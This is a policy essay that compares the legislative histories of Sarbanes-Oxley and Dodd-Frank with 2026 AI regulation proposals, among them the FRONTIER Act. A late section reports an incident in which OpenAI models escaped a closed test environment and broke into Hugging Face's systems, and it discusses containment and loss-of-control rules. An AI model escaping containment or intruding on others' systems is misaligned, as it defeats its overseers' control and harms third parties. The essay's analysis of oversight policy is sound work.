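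The ten laws also contained more regulation than the other fifteen, measured by their restrictive language and complexity, and more regulation followed them. One of the three crises, however, had a much weaker effect than the other two. These results support the claim that crises lead to stricter laws, but they don't show that the laws are worse. Romano writes that the iron law does not imply that the added regulation is ill-judged. She left out Sarbanes-Oxley because it covers all kinds of business. In *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), Peter Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge also tested the link between crises and financial laws. According to Gould and Van Loo, they found that it holds better for securities laws than for banking laws.

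Case studies of seven major financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, point to triggers besides financial panic, including a close election, a bank merger and a pandemic. In 1998, Citicorp and the insurer Travelers announced a merger they would soon have had to partly undo under existing law. The next year, Congress removed barriers between banking and insurance that reformers had attacked for two decades. The seven laws come from different periods and include some that loosened rules, but scholars chose them by judgment, so the case studies can't establish how often panic matters.

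Ready-made proposals can also change a great deal in Congress. Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed a consumer finance agency in 2007, before the worst of the crisis. The House voted for a five-member commission. Republican senators suggested a single-director bureau inside the Federal Reserve, and that design became law, although nearly all Republicans voted against the bill.

One of the seven cases shows how expensive it can be to wait for better information. In 1981 about 85% of US savings and loan associations, which specialized in home mortgages, lost money. Congress did not pass a thorough rescue until 1989. Closing the insolvent associations in 1985 might have cost about $15 billion, but the eventual cost was about $160 billion.

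### Banks after Dodd-Frank

Large banks now have much more capital. Common equity, the most reliable kind, rose from 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.2% in early 2016 at the banks in the Federal Reserve's stress tests. Dodd-Frank accounts for only part of the increase, since regulators had begun stress tests in 2009 and a new Basel accord also raised capital requirements.

Changes in the derivatives market are easier to attribute to Dodd-Frank. Clearing houses handled about 15% of swaps, the main type of privately traded derivative, in 2007. By 2015, after Dodd-Frank had made clearing compulsory for many swaps, they handled about 75%. But clearing also concentrates risk in the clearing houses. Romano adds that it created new risks for pension funds because of how their required deposits are handled.

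Compliance is expensive, but most estimates of the total cost come from the companies that have to pay it. Industry estimates for the conflict minerals rule alone ran from $9 billion to $16 billion, according to Romano. Small banks have fewer loans over which to spread compliance costs. The number of insured banks and savings institutions fell from about 7,700 at the end of 2010 to about 5,400 at the end of 2018, or roughly 4% a year. But it had already been falling by about 3% a year since 1984, and low interest rates after the crisis also discouraged people from starting banks.

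The pandemic was the system's first severe test. In March 2020 the large banks kept lending and none failed, which fits the view that higher capital had made them safer. But the Federal Reserve cut interest rates to almost zero and bought bonds without a set limit, and Congress provided $454 billion to back the Fed's emergency lending. Nobody knows how the banks would have done without that help.

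### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faces Dodd-Frank's stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Medium-sized banks had lobbied hard for the change, and Gould and Van Loo note that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were among its main backers. Some Democrats joined the Republican majority in voting for it.

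The rollback came eight years after Dodd-Frank. Congress had also taken eight years to exempt the smallest companies from the auditor's report under Sarbanes-Oxley, and Romano cites that delay as proof that financial laws are hard to revise. Coffee thought Congress and regulators usually trim excessive rules quickly. Neither says how long a revision should take, so an eight-year delay can support either view.

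Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, with about $209 billion in assets, between the old threshold and the new one. It had invested customers' deposits in long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Most of the deposits were above the insured limit, and customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Signature Bank failed on March 12.

There is a fairly good case that weakening Dodd-Frank contributed to Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it had to hold in December 2022. Supervisors would then have had a clear violation to act on three months before the run. Congress was only partly responsible, because its 2018 law let the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve chose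 to relax many of those rules in 2019.

Other evidence points to weaknesses in stress test design and supervision. The stress tests of the time assumed that interest rates would fall in a crisis, so they would probably have missed the bank's main weakness. Supervisors had also seen many of the bank's problems but did not force it to fix them in time, and 31 supervisory findings were still unresolved when it failed. The old rules would have made a failure less likely, but would not necessarily have prevented it.

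The failures also showed a limit to Dodd-Frank's promise to end rescues. Regulators feared that the panic would spread, so they protected every depositor at both banks, including those with balances above the insured limit. They did this with older powers rather than the law's new procedure for winding up large firms.

Opponents of the consumer bureau have weakened it without repealing it. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. The tax and spending law of July 2025, whose final version left the accounting oversight board in place, cut the maximum funding the bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve from 12% to 6.5% of a base tied to the Fed's operating expenses.

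## How AI policy writers use the two laws, 2023–2026

Two reports published in March 2026 advise governments to prepare for an AI crisis, but they base that advice on opposite views of Dodd-Frank. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers the response to the 2008 financial crisis, including Dodd-Frank, a relative success. Asad Ramzanali, director of AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research center, thinks the law was a missed opportunity.

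### Dodd-Frank as a success

Chatham House compared three crises to find out when a shock leads to lasting changes in governance. It argues that the response to 2008 succeeded because four conditions held at once:

- All the major economies suffered similar harm, so they had reason to cooperate.
- Central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a forum of large economies, already existed.
- Experts understood how the panic was spreading.
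- Emergency powers let a few officials act without the usual approvals.

The COVID-19 pandemic did at least as much harm but led to few lasting international rules. Governments argued about where the virus came from, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything. The third case is WannaCry, malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Britain reorganized its cyber defenses afterwards, but no international body had the authority to do the same across borders.

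Chatham House therefore wants governments to draft agreements now and keep them ready. Its model is an amendment to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases. American officials had drafted the amendment years before governments adopted it in 2016. Chatham House would also give AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, a formal role in a crisis. Emergency powers would take effect under preset conditions, and courts would limit their use.

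The four conditions fit the bank rescues of 2008 much better than they fit Dodd-Frank. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve could act within days, but Dodd-Frank needed 60 votes in the Senate and took 22 months. Legislators also probably lacked a clear view of the causes, since Congress's own commission on the crisis did not report until six months after the law passed. Chatham House acknowledges that the success of the response "remains disputed". Its evidence is mostly about how much governments reformed, rather than whether the new rules were good, which is what Roberta Romano and Dodd-Frank's defenders disagree about.

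### Dodd-Frank as a missed chance

In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) fears a financial crisis in which investors lose faith in AI companies and the losses spread through the economy as they did in 2008. He cites analysts at J.P. Morgan who expect $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and estimate that the industry would need revenues of $650 billion a year to justify it. He mentions mass unemployment and a national security incident as other possible AI crises but doesn't discuss them, so his argument applies to an accident caused by an AI system only by analogy.

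Ramzanali believes that when Congress is in a hurry, it sets aside any reform that takes time to work out. In his view, Dodd-Frank added complicated supervision to the banking system when it should have changed its structure, and the largest banks are now bigger than they were before 2008. He also cites the rescue of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in 2023, although that came after Congress had weakened Dodd-Frank.

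In the paper, he writes that Congress put Dodd-Frank together quickly, without time for much debate. But in *We Must Prepare For an AI Bubble Now*, a TIME article he wrote with the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, he complains of "months of inaction" before the law passed. Both could be true if officials first lost time for lack of ideas and then rushed the drafting, but the law took 22 months, which is hard to call quick.

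Ramzanali has better evidence about which ideas were available. Elizabeth Warren had proposed a consumer finance agency before the crisis, and Congress later created one. Bolder ideas, such as letting post offices offer bank accounts, got serious attention only about five years after the crash. He told Justin Hendrix in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026) that people reacting to a crisis lack the "imaginative capacity" for big ideas. This is plausible, but Congress might well have rejected postal banking in 2010 even if someone had written the bill.

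He wants Congress to start debating a list of reforms now. One is a ban on circular financing, in which, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that spends the money on the investor's chips. Another is a "Glass-Steagall for AI", which would separate AI models from the data centers that run them. It is named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. He would also turn the data centers of failed companies into a public computing service.

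Ramzanali would ban circular financing only if it turned out to have helped cause the crash. This partly answers Romano's complaint that legislators act before they know what went wrong. But Ramzanali's list also includes bans on workplace surveillance and on advertising based on personal data. Early debate can improve such proposals, though they would still have little to do with a crash. Romano objected to Dodd-Frank's rule on conflict minerals for the same reason.

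### Borrowing from Sarbanes-Oxley

*Sarbanes-Oxley for AI*, a February 2026 preprint, uses the older law as a template. It argues that AI companies report on the abilities and safety of their own products, that nobody outside checks these reports, and that no executive is personally liable if they are false. The comparison with accounting is loose on one point, because public companies already had outside auditors before the 2002 law tightened the rules for them. The preprint proposes four remedies modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley: personal certification by executives, independent audits, an oversight body and internal controls. It adds two with no counterpart in finance: requiring companies to disclose features that make a chatbot seem human, and preventing them from escaping blame by treating an AI system as a legal person.

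The research that Cunningham cited gives some reason to prefer certification to audits of internal controls. AI auditors would also have a harder job than financial auditors, who check a company's figures against detailed rules that their profession has developed over many decades. No comparable rules exist for deciding whether an AI model is safe.

### Warnings about laws made in fear

Two other writers warn about badly aimed AI laws without relying on either finance statute. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) discusses the printing press, elevators, comic books and video games, and finds that people repeatedly marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. He thinks legislators can't know enough to write good rules for a technology that is still changing, and that agencies then struggle to update those rules. He would leave most AI problems to general law, such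 as fraud law and the right to sue for harm.

Dickinson's argument is close to Romano's iron law, but many of his examples are moral panics, in which the danger was small or imaginary. Enron's shareholders and the homeowners of 2008 lost real money. His history is therefore a better guide to laws that legislators pass out of fear of AI than to laws that follow a serious AI incident. Dickinson and John Coffee both draw on Mancur Olson's theory of organized groups. Coffee concluded from it that reformers must act while the public is angry, but Dickinson concludes that large technology companies will shape the rules from the start, so there should be few rules.

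Leicht's *Against Wake-Up Calls* addresses people who expect an AI disaster to make their preferred policies possible. His precedent is the Maginot Line, fortifications that France built for another First World War and German tanks went around in 1940. He argues that a shock may produce a law against the wrong danger, because the first harm to make headlines could be minor, such as a faked video that causes a stock market panic. By the time a more important harm occurs, politicians will have taken their positions and written their laws.

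Leicht also doubts that the right shock would be noticed in time. A cyberattack carried out with AI may look like any other, and investigators may need years to trace a pathogen. He thinks near misses attract hardly any political attention.

### The FRONTIER Act and the incident of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models from the developer OpenAI escaped from a closed environment during an internal security test. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and code. On July 23, a week after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. Its lead sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

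Most of the work on the bill came before the incident, though the bill looks like a reaction to it. It grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft dated June 2. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the disclosure also came after a draft of the AI Kill Switch Act, a separate bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a response to a dangerous AI system.

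| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Date on the discussion draft behind the FRONTIER Act |
| July 13 | Date on the draft of the AI Kill Switch Act |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI says that its models were involved |
| July 22 | Date on the text of the FRONTIER Act |
| July 23 | Sponsors introduce the FRONTIER Act and announce the AI Kill Switch Act |

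Like John Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, the sponsors used the incident to promote the bill. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that such escapes "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said that researchers and advocacy groups had helped improve the June draft.

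The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets duties that grow with a developer's size. Anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model would have to publish a report on each new model when releasing it. These developers would also have to tell the Commerce Department about a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. The June draft had allowed 15 days.

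Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they were following it. Those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan was good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

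Some of these duties resemble those in Sarbanes-Oxley. The yearly audit must assess the developer's internal controls, and the auditor cannot have a financial stake in the developer. The verifier must certify that its report is accurate and leaves out nothing important. But the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, a job that Sarbanes-Oxley gives to independent directors.

The FRONTIER Act deals with the July incident reasonably well, though mostly through disclosure. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident even if it does no harm, and the verifier must examine models that a company uses only internally. But the bill does not define loss of control or specify how a developer must contain a model during tests. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, said in August that containment was only "assumed in the bill" and that he wanted explicit guidelines,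 according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The AI Kill Switch Act fits the incident less well. Its emergency powers generally cover only incidents outside structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* noted that sponsors cited the escape in support of the bill, even though the government might not have been able to use those powers in response to it.

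The case counts partly against Leicht. The harm was limited, but Congress took notice within days, and OpenAI identified its models' role five days after the first disclosure. Congress did not quickly pass a law, though. Subramanyam wanted the committee to vote in September, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows the bill still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee early that month. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills between the start of the summer and September 17, and that none had reached the floor. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of an AI safety law before the November elections might be remote.

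Congress had still not set a federal standard by December, when *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) described one as a possible result of those elections. Four and a half months is not unusually long, since Sarbanes-Oxley became law 240 days after Enron's bankruptcy. But the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

### Where AI differs from finance

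Congress has less research on remedies to draw on for AI than it had for finance in 2002, when there were some studies of audit committees and auditors' consulting work. The FRONTIER Act would let each would-be verifier propose its own tests and methods, which suggests that nobody has settled on good ones. Verifiers would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, though there is no accepted way to measure either. Similar laws in California and New York could supply evidence, but the bill would replace their rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with a national standard.

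Finding the cause would probably also be harder after an AI crisis than after a financial one, though it depends on the incident. Regulators could inspect the banks' books after the 2008 crisis, but Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. The July incident was an easy case because the developer admitted its part. If a criminal group had used a stolen model, investigators might have taken much longer to find out that AI was involved.

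**Agencies able to act.** The gap between finance and AI is widest here. The SEC and the Federal Reserve were decades old in 2008 and had large staffs, yet regulators missed nearly half of Dodd-Frank's deadlines. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal office. It had no law of its own when a House committee approved a bill to give it one in June 2026 (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center and put it in charge of the new verifiers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the main rules.

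**Ease of revision.** Congress would find AI law no easier to revise than financial law, because a new AI law would face the same two chambers and the same 60-vote hurdle in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the rules for developers' risk plans every year, which is more regular than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley. Every two years the Under Secretary must also review the thresholds that decide which developers the law covers, but can only raise them, so the agency could not extend the law to developers who learn to build dangerous models with less computing power. Gould and Van Loo recommended the opposite for financial rules, a minimum that agencies can tighten but not loosen.

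These reviews are much weaker than Romano's sunset clause, which would make Congress vote on whether to keep the law. The June draft did include one expiry date, which would have ended its override of state AI laws after three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. AI companies generally want a single national standard, so the deadline would have given them a reason to return to Congress and bargain. A sunset on the whole law would instead encourage them to wait for it to lapse.

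Speed of change is clearly a bigger problem for AI regulation than for financial regulation. Romano blamed the failures of financial regulation mainly on how fast markets change, and AI changes faster still. Congress took eight years to make its first big revision of Dodd-Frank. About eight years before Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, OpenAI published its first GPT model, which could not reliably write a coherent page.
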